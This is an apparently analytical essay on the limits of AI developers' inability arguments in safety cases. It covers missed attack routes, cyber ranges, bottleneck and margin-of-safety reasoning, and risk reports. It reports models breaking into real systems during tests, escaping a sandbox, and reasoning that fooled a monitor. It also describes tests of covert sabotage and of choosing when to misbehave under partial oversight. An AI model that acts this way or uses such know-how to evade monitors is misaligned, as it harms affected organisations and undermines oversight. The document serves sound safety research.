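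Anthropic's first search for incidents had a similar weakness. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but Anthropic later found that it had left out a set of runs that also had access. The fourth incident, from January, was in that set, so reading the original 141,006 records more carefully would not have found it. In the formula for a failed search, raising e would not have helped because the problem was coverage.

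Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records it selected. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The first search had found three incidents and the second found four, with three in both, so the overlap method estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none were missed. But four incidents are too few for a reliable estimate, and both searches would miss any incident that showed none of the signs.

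Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behavior. In July, it described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The edits made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

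Anthropic's tests before release had not detected this behaviour. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within the permitted limits. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could reproduce the behaviour easily. When Anthropic simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the automated tester was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also did these things only when they thought, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. This test would have detected the problem in most runs, but nobody had thought of it before the release.

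A second check would also have failed. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's work afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated when it was not. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### A network with no planted way in

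In the AI Security Institute's earlier cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, its experts arranged the weaknesses into a chain from first access to the final goal, so the evaluators knew at least one working route before the test began. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

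The institute did not plant an attack route in Zero Energy, its hardest range. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute wanted to see whether models could find their own way through a network whose designers had analysed likely threats and had the security design reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months, that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break in.

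| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, but they started with more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they were placed much like an attacker who already has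 a foothold.

Because of that mistake, it is unclear whether the models could have got in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately. The result does show that, once the models had a foothold, they could find a route to the goal that nobody had put there for them, and that they did so every time.

Zero Energy is a better test of evaluators' foresight than a practice network with a hidden flaw, because nobody planted the route. Unless the designers knowingly accepted some weaknesses, they and their reviewers had missed any route that remained. But the 23 successes do not show what fraction of routes experts miss, since the designers may have found and closed 50 routes and missed only one. All 23 runs used the same network, so together they are a single test of its designers' foresight.

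If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have seen only failed attacks on a carefully reviewed network. Someone could easily have taken this as evidence that the network could not be breached, although it was just as vulnerable as when the Astra models attacked it. Sol's failures are better evidence about what Sol can do, but Thesis9 notes the institute's warning that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

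Constantin reports that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI had been more cautious, saying before it released Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The institute says its results support OpenAI's later decision to give both Astra models the Critical rating.

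### Faults in test design or limits of foresight

Most of these cases can be read as faults in test design. McKerchar takes this view of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos. McKerchar considers the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and concludes from both incidents that security principles people have relied on for three decades still determine what happens. Anthropic partly agrees. It believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it says that carefully checking every connection beforehand would have helped.

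The same reading fits the older cases, where the corrections were also easy to think of. Layzell could have stopped giving points for noise once the circuits began to oscillate. If Palisade had wanted to measure how well the models played chess, it could have stored the position where they could not change it.

On the other reading, the cases show how little evaluators can foresee. All the corrections are easy to name now, but nobody made them at the time. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January, but the company did not discover any of the incidents until July, although it works with specialists and tests its models regularly. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins either. Calling these failures design faults explains what went wrong, but the designers did not know about the faults when they relied on the tests.

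Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the design reading does not account for, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test at the AI Security Institute. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a mistaken belief that it was offline cannot explain the incident. A sealed environment would have hidden the behaviour without removing it.

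The design reading better explains how to prevent a repeat of Anthropic's four incidents, because people overlooked something they knew how to check. The incidents are good evidence that a serious error can stay in a competent organisation's list of assumptions for months, though only weak evidence of any deep limit on human foresight. A developer making an inability argument has to allow for such an error, whether or not it was avoidable.

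The missed route in Zero Energy is harder to blame on carelessness. Apart from the mistake about starting access, its builders were as cautious as evaluators should be. They spent months on the design, followed many standard practices and asked outsiders to review it. The reviewers looked for ways in as well as checking that the test would run. Of these cases, Zero Energy best supports the view that diligent experts can miss a route that a current model will find.

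### How many of the methods were beyond imagining

Evaluators may fail to list a method that they could have imagined. If experts understand the method as soon as they see it, they could probably have thought of it themselves. Arbital's air conditioner example suggests this test, because even a drawing of one would have baffled people in the 11th century.

| Case | Kind of surprise | Did experts understand the method once they saw it? |
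|---|---|---|
| Circuits that picked up radio signals | Familiar method, false belief about the environment | Yes |
| Circuits that oscillated as intended | New method | Only partly |
| Step-by-step prompting | New method | Broadly |
| Altered chess position | Familiar method | Yes |
| Anthropic's four incidents | False belief about the environment | Yes |
| OpenAI models' escape from a test | Unknown flaw of a familiar kind | Yes |
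| Zero Energy | Unlisted route, with a mistake in the set-up | Apparently |

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the flaw that its models used to escape, but security experts know that most complex software contains undiscovered flaws. They could have listed "an unknown flaw in the test environment" without knowing where it was. For Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute says that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". Constantin says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The Institute says it had not seen such research in its ranges before, but human security researchers work in the same way.

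None of the cases involving AI models clearly depended on a method that experts could not have imagined. The only good candidate is the set of working oscillators that a simple algorithm found by trial and error in 2002. Even there, the researchers understood the parts and could see that the circuits worked, though they could not fully explain why.

This is limited evidence that unimaginable methods are rare. Anthropic's incidents shared a cause, so it is safer to count them once, which leaves five separate cases involving AI models. If 45% of all such surprises involved unimaginable methods, the chance of seeing none in five cases would be about 5% (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Five cases can therefore rule out only shares above about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, and only if they are a fair sample. They are not, because people can report a method only after they notice it, and they are more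 likely to notice one they understand. Hindsight can also make a method look easier to imagine than it was. Step-by-step prompting seems obvious now, but researchers who had strong reasons to improve their scores took well over a year to establish that it worked.

The balance could also change as models improve. The break-ins at Anthropic relied on basic techniques, while the models that solved Zero Energy a few months later had to do their own research. A model that does more original research will probably find more methods that are new to experts, though most may still be easy to understand afterwards.

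An inability argument depends on whether the evaluators would have thought of a route, and it is no sounder because they could have. But they can improve more if the routes they missed were ones they could have imagined. Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting probability of a working route is 20%, the tests are perfect, and coverage (the chance that a working route, if one exists, is among those tested) is 0.8. A failed search lowers the probability to about 4.8%. Suppose also that nine-tenths of the missing coverage is routes that experts could imagine, and that a second team would think of 90% of these. If that team also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.9%. If instead nine-tenths of the missing coverage is routes that nobody could imagine, the second team's work lowers the probability only to about 4.4%.

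## Inability claims that do not rest on a list of routes

A second red team adds little if nobody could imagine the missing routes. To cover those, a developer needs a reason why every route would fail, including unlisted ones. That reason could be a limit set by logic or physics, a bottleneck (a resource, skill or step that every route must use), a general weakness of the model, or a wide gap between what the model can do and what the harm requires.

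### Limits set by logic or physics

To rely on a limit, a developer starts from a proof that nobody can do a certain thing to any system that fits a certain description, then shows that the real system fits it. The one-time pad, an encryption method, is an example. The sender combines each letter of a message with a letter from a secret random key and never reuses any part of the key. If somebody intercepts three encrypted letters, each of the 17,576 possible three-letter messages (26³) could have produced them with exactly one key, and every key is equally likely. The interceptor therefore learns only the length of the message, and more intelligence or faster computers would not help.

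The proof applies only if people use each key once. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some pages of key twice, so the proof did not apply to messages encrypted with those pages, and American codebreakers read parts of them.

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher described a less obvious way in which a computer running a cipher differs from the cipher itself. To decrypt a message with RSA, a widely used cipher, a computer raises a number to a secret power. A common method goes through the binary digits of the power one at a time, squaring the running result for each digit and multiplying once more if the digit is 1. The power 13, for example, is 1101 in binary, so three of its four digits need the extra multiplication. The time a decryption takes therefore depends on the secret power.

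Kocher showed that an attacker who times many decryptions can work out a secret key one binary digit at a time. For a key of 1,024 digits, the attacker chooses between two possibilities about 1,024 times instead of searching through 2^1024 possible keys. Cryptographers call this a side-channel attack because it uses a physical by-product of the calculation, such as timing or power consumption. Programmers can block Kocher's version by mixing a random number into each decryption, but somebody had to think of the attack first.

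Nobody has proved that RSA is secure, even on paper. People believe it is because many able mathematicians have failed to find a fast way to factor large numbers. The Paris Academy was in a similar position on squaring the circle before anyone had proved it impossible. Kocher's attack would work even if there is no fast way to factor large numbers.

Limits of this kind rule out few of the harms in a safety case. People have already broken into networks and built weapons, so neither is impossible. A limit is more likely to rule out a single step toward a harm, and a model may have a way around that step. For example, a model that can't decrypt a message might still read it on the sender's computer before it is encrypted.

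### Bottlenecks that every route must pass

A bottleneck argument has two premises: every route to the harm uses a certain resource, and neither the model nor anyone using it can get that resource. A nuclear weapon, for example, needs enriched uranium or plutonium whatever its design, because very few materials can sustain the explosive chain reaction. A model might think of a better design than any engineer has, but its user would still need the material, so the developer does not have to list the possible designs.

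The argument fails if somebody finds a substitute. In 1914 almost all military explosives depended on nitrates, and most of the world's supply came from Chile. The British navy cut Germany off from that supply. But the chemical company BASF had opened a factory in 1913 that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and by 1915 it was turning ammonia into nitrates for munitions. Anyone who had argued that Germany could not fight a long war without Chilean nitrate would have been wrong, because Germany could make the nitrate it needed.

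The argument also fails if somebody can buy the resource. Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment from a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan before giving up its nuclear programme in 2003. Some users already have the hands-on laboratory skill that a developer might name as the bottleneck for biological harms, and others could hire someone who has it. Someone can also supply physical access. The control computers at an Iranian nuclear plant were not on the internet, but the Stuxnet worm still damaged machinery there, probably because someone carried it in on a USB drive.

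When every route to a harm seems to need the same scarce material, evaluators can estimate the chance of a working route without estimating what share of routes their search covered. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that some route avoids the material and a 3% chance that a user could obtain it. The chance of a working route is then at most 5%, however many routes the evaluators failed to list. The 2% could still be too low if evaluators fail to think of a substitute. But looking for a substitute for one material is a much narrower task than listing every way to cause a harm, and specialists in that material can check the answer.

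Some harms may have no identifiable bottleneck. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the work from accelerating further. One might still appear later, but a developer could not base a safety case on a bottleneck that nobody has identified.

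### A general weakness of the model

Sometimes the missing resource is an ability. Anthropic (2025) used this argument in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a rehearsal for the risk reports that it expected to need for stronger models. The company wanted to show that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. It made two claims about what the model could do:

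- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.

A further claim, that the model probably had no stable dangerous goals, belongs to a trustworthiness argument.

Anthropic had tried hardest to draw out the model's ability in small software projects, but even there the model often made clear errors on longer tasks. It sometimes got two-digit sums wrong, called functions that do not exist and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. To test concealment, Anthropic gave the model a harmless main task and a secret harmful one. When the model wrote out its reasoning at length, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task.

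Anthropic concluded that this evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that require long, reliable work without detection, and less reassuring about harms that a single action could cause. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes would complete a 40-step plan about 13% of the time (0.95^40), but a one-step plan 95% of the time. Anthropic also examined nine routes separately, because it did not think the general claims were sufficient on their own. It was least able to rule out the model leaking confidential information to harm the company, though it considered this route the furthest from a catastrophe.

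A model's unreliability also helps when evaluators have missed a route. Anthropic expected that if Opus 4 attempted sabotage, it would often fail visibly, so staff would notice and add safeguards. A clumsy model could therefore reveal an unlisted route before it succeeded in using it. This depends on someone watching, however, and Anthropic later took months to notice that other Claude models had broken into real systems during tests.

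Anthropic asked METR to check the report. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low and that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, but they questioned several parts of the reasoning:

- With very expensive scaffolding, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts, Opus 4 might reliably complete software tasks that take an hour.
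- Anthropic's training for reliability may have used mostly short tasks, in which case the model could still have been holding back on long ones.
- The claim about concealment did not say how complex a task had to be. METR suggested giving a length of task beyond which the model could not hide what it was doing.
- The model might reason "instinctually" about harmful aims without writing anything down.

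METR did not think the possibility of better scaffolding changed the conclusion, partly because of the cost and partly because hour-long software tasks are probably far easier than sabotage. The suggestion about task length seems the most useful of the four, since later tests can refute a claim with a number in it.

An average can also make a weakness look more general than it is. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it should succeed half the time on tasks that take experts that long. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who called GPT-5 unreliable at two-hour tasks would be right on average, but a dangerous two-hour task might be among those it always completes.

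A claim of general weakness can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's pilot report used evidence up to August 20, 2025, and the company completed it on October 26. By then Claude Sonnet 4.5 was public, and Anthropic said the report did not cover it.

### Whether a test of planning would help

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well a model plans, because a model that plans badly should be less likely to devise its own routes.

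One of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 came close to this. The model had to decide how often to take a harmful action when overseers checked only some of its work. If it acted too often they would catch it, and if it acted too rarely it might never act. Suppose it has 1,000 opportunities and overseers check a random 1% of them. If it acts on 10%, its chance of acting at least once without being caught is about 37%. If it acts on 0.5%, the chance is about 94%, but at 0.01% it falls to about 9%. Opus 4 did extremely badly in the conditions most like real use, and somewhat better when it could easily foresee which work the overseers would check. Anthropic used only the standard prompt, so the result may understate the model's ability.

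A larger problem with the proposal is that a system can find an unlisted route without planning. The evolutionary algorithm that produced a radio by accident could not plan at all. A model that can easily make thousands of attempts and check which ones work may not need much planning either.

Poor planning in one field is also weak evidence that a model cannot plan in another. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. Yet one of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, found its own way through the Zero Energy practice network every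 time it tried.

The difference probably has a lot to do with feedback, which is quick in a network break-in and slow in research. Developers should therefore test planning in the field where the harm would occur. For example, they could ask the model for routes into a practice network and count the good ones missing from the red team's list. A model that never adds to the list is less likely to surprise its evaluators, provided it was trying during the test.

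### A margin of safety

A very weak model such as GPT-2 is safe by a wide margin, and Clymer and colleagues propose measuring that margin with graded tasks. For cyberattacks, evaluators would test each skill an attack requires and arrange a series of tasks, from simple exercises up to an unaided attack on a real target. If a model gets no further than the second task, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and the real attack.

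The developer then has to show that no unlisted route is easier than the known ones by more than the margin, and that better tools, more training or a larger budget will not close the margin. Evaluators have to judge how much easier an unknown route could be, but they no longer have to be sure that they have found every route.

Time horizons provide one scale for this. METR (2026) estimated in January that Opus 4 had a 50% time horizon of 101 minutes. Suppose that a dangerous task would take a human expert about 135 hours, or 80 times as long. Since 2^6.3 is about 80, the horizon has to double about 6.3 times to reach the task. If D is the length of the dangerous task and M is the model's horizon:

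time until the margin closes = log₂(D / M) × doubling time

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which models it includes. The last row below halves the shortest estimate because, according to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months.

| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Time to close an 80-fold margin |
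|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 41 months |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 27 months |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 18 months |
| Twice the pace since 2024 | 44 days | 9 months |

Newsroom America describes METR's earlier plot as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to the second row. The last row is the least certain. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, which would give anywhere from 14 months down to 6, and METR measured progress on an index of many benchmarks rather than in task length. Outsiders also can't examine the estimate properly, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

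So far, the shorter estimates have been more accurate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Twelve hours is about seven times the horizon of Opus 4, released less than nine months earlier, so the horizon had doubled about every three months. By June, it was unclear whether the margin in the example still existed, because METR had two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, one counting cheating as failure and the other as success, and 135 hours lies between them.

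These figures describe progress from one model to the next, so the table shows how soon a developer will need a new argument for its newest model. The margin for a model already in use, such as Opus 4, shrinks instead when people find better ways to run or retrain it, as happened with the chess engines that learned to play without a queen. A larger token budget can reduce the margin a lot. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, extra tokens lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold, or by 2.8 doublings. If the same happened to the model in the example, 3.5 of the 6.3 doublings would remain.

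A developer also has to choose a success rate, and 50% is too high if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. On the kind of curve METR fits to its results, the model would have a 5% chance of completing tasks about 30 times as long as its 50% horizon. Twenty independent attempts would give it a 64% chance of at least one success, and only 1.4 doublings of the margin would be left. GPT-5's results suggest that attempts at the same task are far from independent, so repetition would probably raise the chance of success by less than this.

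### How well anyone can measure the margin

Doubling a task's length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling adds about the same difficulty. If a model has a time horizon of three minutes and a dangerous task takes people four hours, the task is 80 times as long as the horizon, or 6.3 doublings. More than three of those doublings fall in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so the margin is only about half as wide as the 80-fold gap suggests.

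The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimate for the dangerous task did not shift with them, an 80-fold margin could be anywhere from 35-fold to 184-fold. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would close in 22 to 32 months.

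Long tasks matter most here, and performance on them is even harder to measure. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it introduced in January. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

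There is also evidence that the margin is wider than such tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Many crimes, like real work, are messier than a test with automatic scoring. If the 33-fold difference applied to a dangerous task, it would add about five doublings to the margin. But a developer should be cautious about relying on this extra margin for cyberattacks, because an attacker gets quick feedback, much as a model does in a test, and rarely needs to succeed 80% of the time.

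### Comparing the four arguments

| Argument | Strength if its premises are true | Shelf life | What evaluators might fail to imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from logic or physics | Complete, for the system described | Permanent, unless the real system changes | A difference between the real system and the description |
| Bottleneck | Very strong | Often decades for a rare material, much less for anything people can buy | A substitute or a new supplier |
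| General weakness | Moderate, and weak for one-step harms | Months, until a better model or scaffold | A route that does not need the missing ability |
| Margin of safety | Strong if wide, weak if narrow | Months to a few years | A shortcut that saves more than the margin |

A bottleneck is the best basis for a developer's inability claim, because limits cover few harms and arguments from a wide margin or a general weakness soon expire. Many cyberattacks may have no bottleneck. In such cases, a wide margin is a better basis than a general weakness, because evaluators can track how fast the margin is shrinking and set a date for retesting.

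Combining arguments helps only if they would not fail for the same reason. Arguments from a general weakness and from a margin of safety usually rely on the same test scores, so both could fail if the model held back or the evaluators prompted it badly. An argument from a bottleneck relies on facts about materials and suppliers, which do not depend on how the model performs on a test.

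## How developers and reviewers now discount inability claims

Developers can rarely point to a bottleneck for the harms that worry them most. As their models have improved, they have more often dropped an inability claim and added safeguards, or kept the claim and admitted they were less sure of it.

### Acting when nobody can rule an ability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. They included classifiers, which are programs that block conversations about making biological weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic added the protections because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could seriously help someone with a basic technical education make such a weapon. It had not shown that Opus 4 could do this. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring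 a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63% on average, and those who had only the internet scored 25%.

Under this rule, a developer that doubts its own tests adds protection. It only has to admit that coverage or the elicitation gap might be bad enough to matter, and does not have to estimate either precisely. The drawback is that some harmless models get expensive safeguards, and some biologists can't get answers to legitimate questions.

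OpenAI applied the same rule to its model Astra in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level of cyber ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Less than four weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that further tests had confirmed the Critical level. One of the tests used 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Evaluators who want evidence about coverage should count cases like this, where the model used ways in that were not on their list.

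Under this rule, a developer can still say it is unable to rule out an ability only if somebody has already described that ability. OpenAI could doubt its answer about cyberattacks because it had defined a Critical level for them years earlier.

An inability claim also needs tests that still separate safe models from dangerous ones. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of its automated tests of autonomy that they no longer helped rule out the next level of concern. The company had to rely more on the judgement of staff who worked with the model. Later that month it revised its safety policy to emphasise pass-or-fail thresholds less and regular assessments, called Risk Reports, more. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers the company's activities as a whole, including its safeguards and the models it runs only internally.

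A broad assessment can include evidence that a test score omits, but it also gives the developer more room to argue. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz worried that reports published every three to six months would not coincide with model releases. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its rating of the risk as very low.

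By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model slightly stronger than Claude Mythos 5. The reason, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), was that the company's "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer registered improvements. METR, which had extensive access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If informed people cannot agree whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is not much use as a trigger.

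### Eight listed routes and everything else

In its August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company tried to limit the risk outside its list as well as the risk on it. The section on misalignment concerns catastrophic harm from models that act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic divides this harm into three parts:

expected harm = harm by eight listed routes + harm by any other route + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered

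The eight routes, which Anthropic calls pathways, fall into pairs:

- holding back on safety research in general, or undermining particular pieces of it
- planting flaws in code, or poisoning training data, to help later models
- escaping from the company, or running inside it without supervision
- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

By definition, this sum covers every harm from misalignment, just as "conventional" and "novel" covered every cyberattack in the cyber template. The second part of the sum contains everything that Anthropic did not think of. In Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that this part is low. The argument takes up about two pages of a 186-page document.

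Anthropic supports Claim 7 with two points. It tried hard to think of ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight. It also argues that, for each, either a model is unlikely to take that route or staff would notice and respond before it did serious harm.

The effort put into the list is only indirect evidence that it covers the possible routes. Lists from several groups working independently would be better evidence, especially if Anthropic reported how much they overlapped. The 2025 pilot report had nine routes, which Bowman (2025) presented as representative in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The February report had eight, plus a heading for "Other pathways". The list may have changed so little while models improved greatly because it is nearly complete, or because the same people are revising the same document.

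The point about the eight routes supports Claim 7 only if the unlisted routes resemble them. As Mowshowitz describes the reasoning in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the clearest form of a danger is unlikely, so the other forms probably are too. This works if the unlisted routes are harder than the listed ones. Evaluators who test only the easiest risk models make the same assumption, and it fails in the same way if they missed an easy one.

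Mowshowitz accepts that the list is useful, but argues that dealing with eight dangers counts for much only if they were a "held out test set", meaning dangers that nobody had in mind when designing the safeguards. Even if Anthropic had designed its safeguards without thinking of any of the eight, and they had stopped all eight, this would show with 95% confidence only that the safeguards stop at least about 69% of such dangers (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05), assuming the eight were a fair sample. Anthropic did have the eight in mind, so its actual evidence is weaker.

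Working through a list of dangerous routes also leaves a larger share of the remaining danger on routes that nobody listed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the listed routes account for 90 of 100 units of danger. If safeguards remove 95% of the danger on those routes but only half of the danger elsewhere, 4.5 units remain on the listed routes and 5 on the others, so more than half of the remaining danger comes from unlisted routes. The more a developer reduces the danger on its listed routes, the more its overall rating depends on a claim like Claim 7.

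Claim 1 could do more to cover the unlisted routes. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and picking the rare occasions when misbehaving would be worthwhile. Because the claim is about general weakness, if it is true, any route that needs secrecy would probably fail, whether or not anyone had listed it.

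Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he trusts the evidence less than Anthropic does because a model with covert abilities might recognise the tests. Anthropic accepts that if Claim 1 failed, many of its other claims would too. Some dangerous methods also work without secrecy. For months, nobody at Anthropic noticed its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, although the company had the records all along.

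A model can also do harm by mistake, without any secrecy. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings as part of the threat, but according to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes them. The assessment therefore leaves out harm by mistake, although the CrowdStrike update showed how much damage a mistake can do.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its analysis. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment might appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than it expects. Anthropic does not include the possibility that the list of routes is incomplete, since all four limitations concern the models.

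Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after the recent incidents. Ord and colleagues recommend allowing for flaws in one's own argument in this way. But Mowshowitz notes that the ratings have no strict definitions, so a reader can't tell whether the discount is twofold or a hundredfold.

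### An omission that surfaced after publication

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to get known kinds of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The rating relied on classifiers that screened conversations as they happened, rewards for outsiders who found ways past the classifiers, and staff vetting of users allowed to work without them.

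Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and judge the answers. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, but many vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. Anthropic admitted in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed the February rating to low.

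In this case, the list included both the harm and the safeguards. Anthropic had even considered people who were exempt from the classifiers, but it had overlooked a place where its models were running. A red team could have attacked the classifiers for another year without learning that some traffic never reached them. Strictly, this was a failure of control, since nobody had claimed that the models lacked the knowledge. But an inability argument also depends on a list, and the people making it would be just as unaware of a gap.

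Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check what people had typed during the whole period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company drew a sensible lesson about its other lists, writing that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

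### What outside reviewers were in a position to find

In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. METR said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

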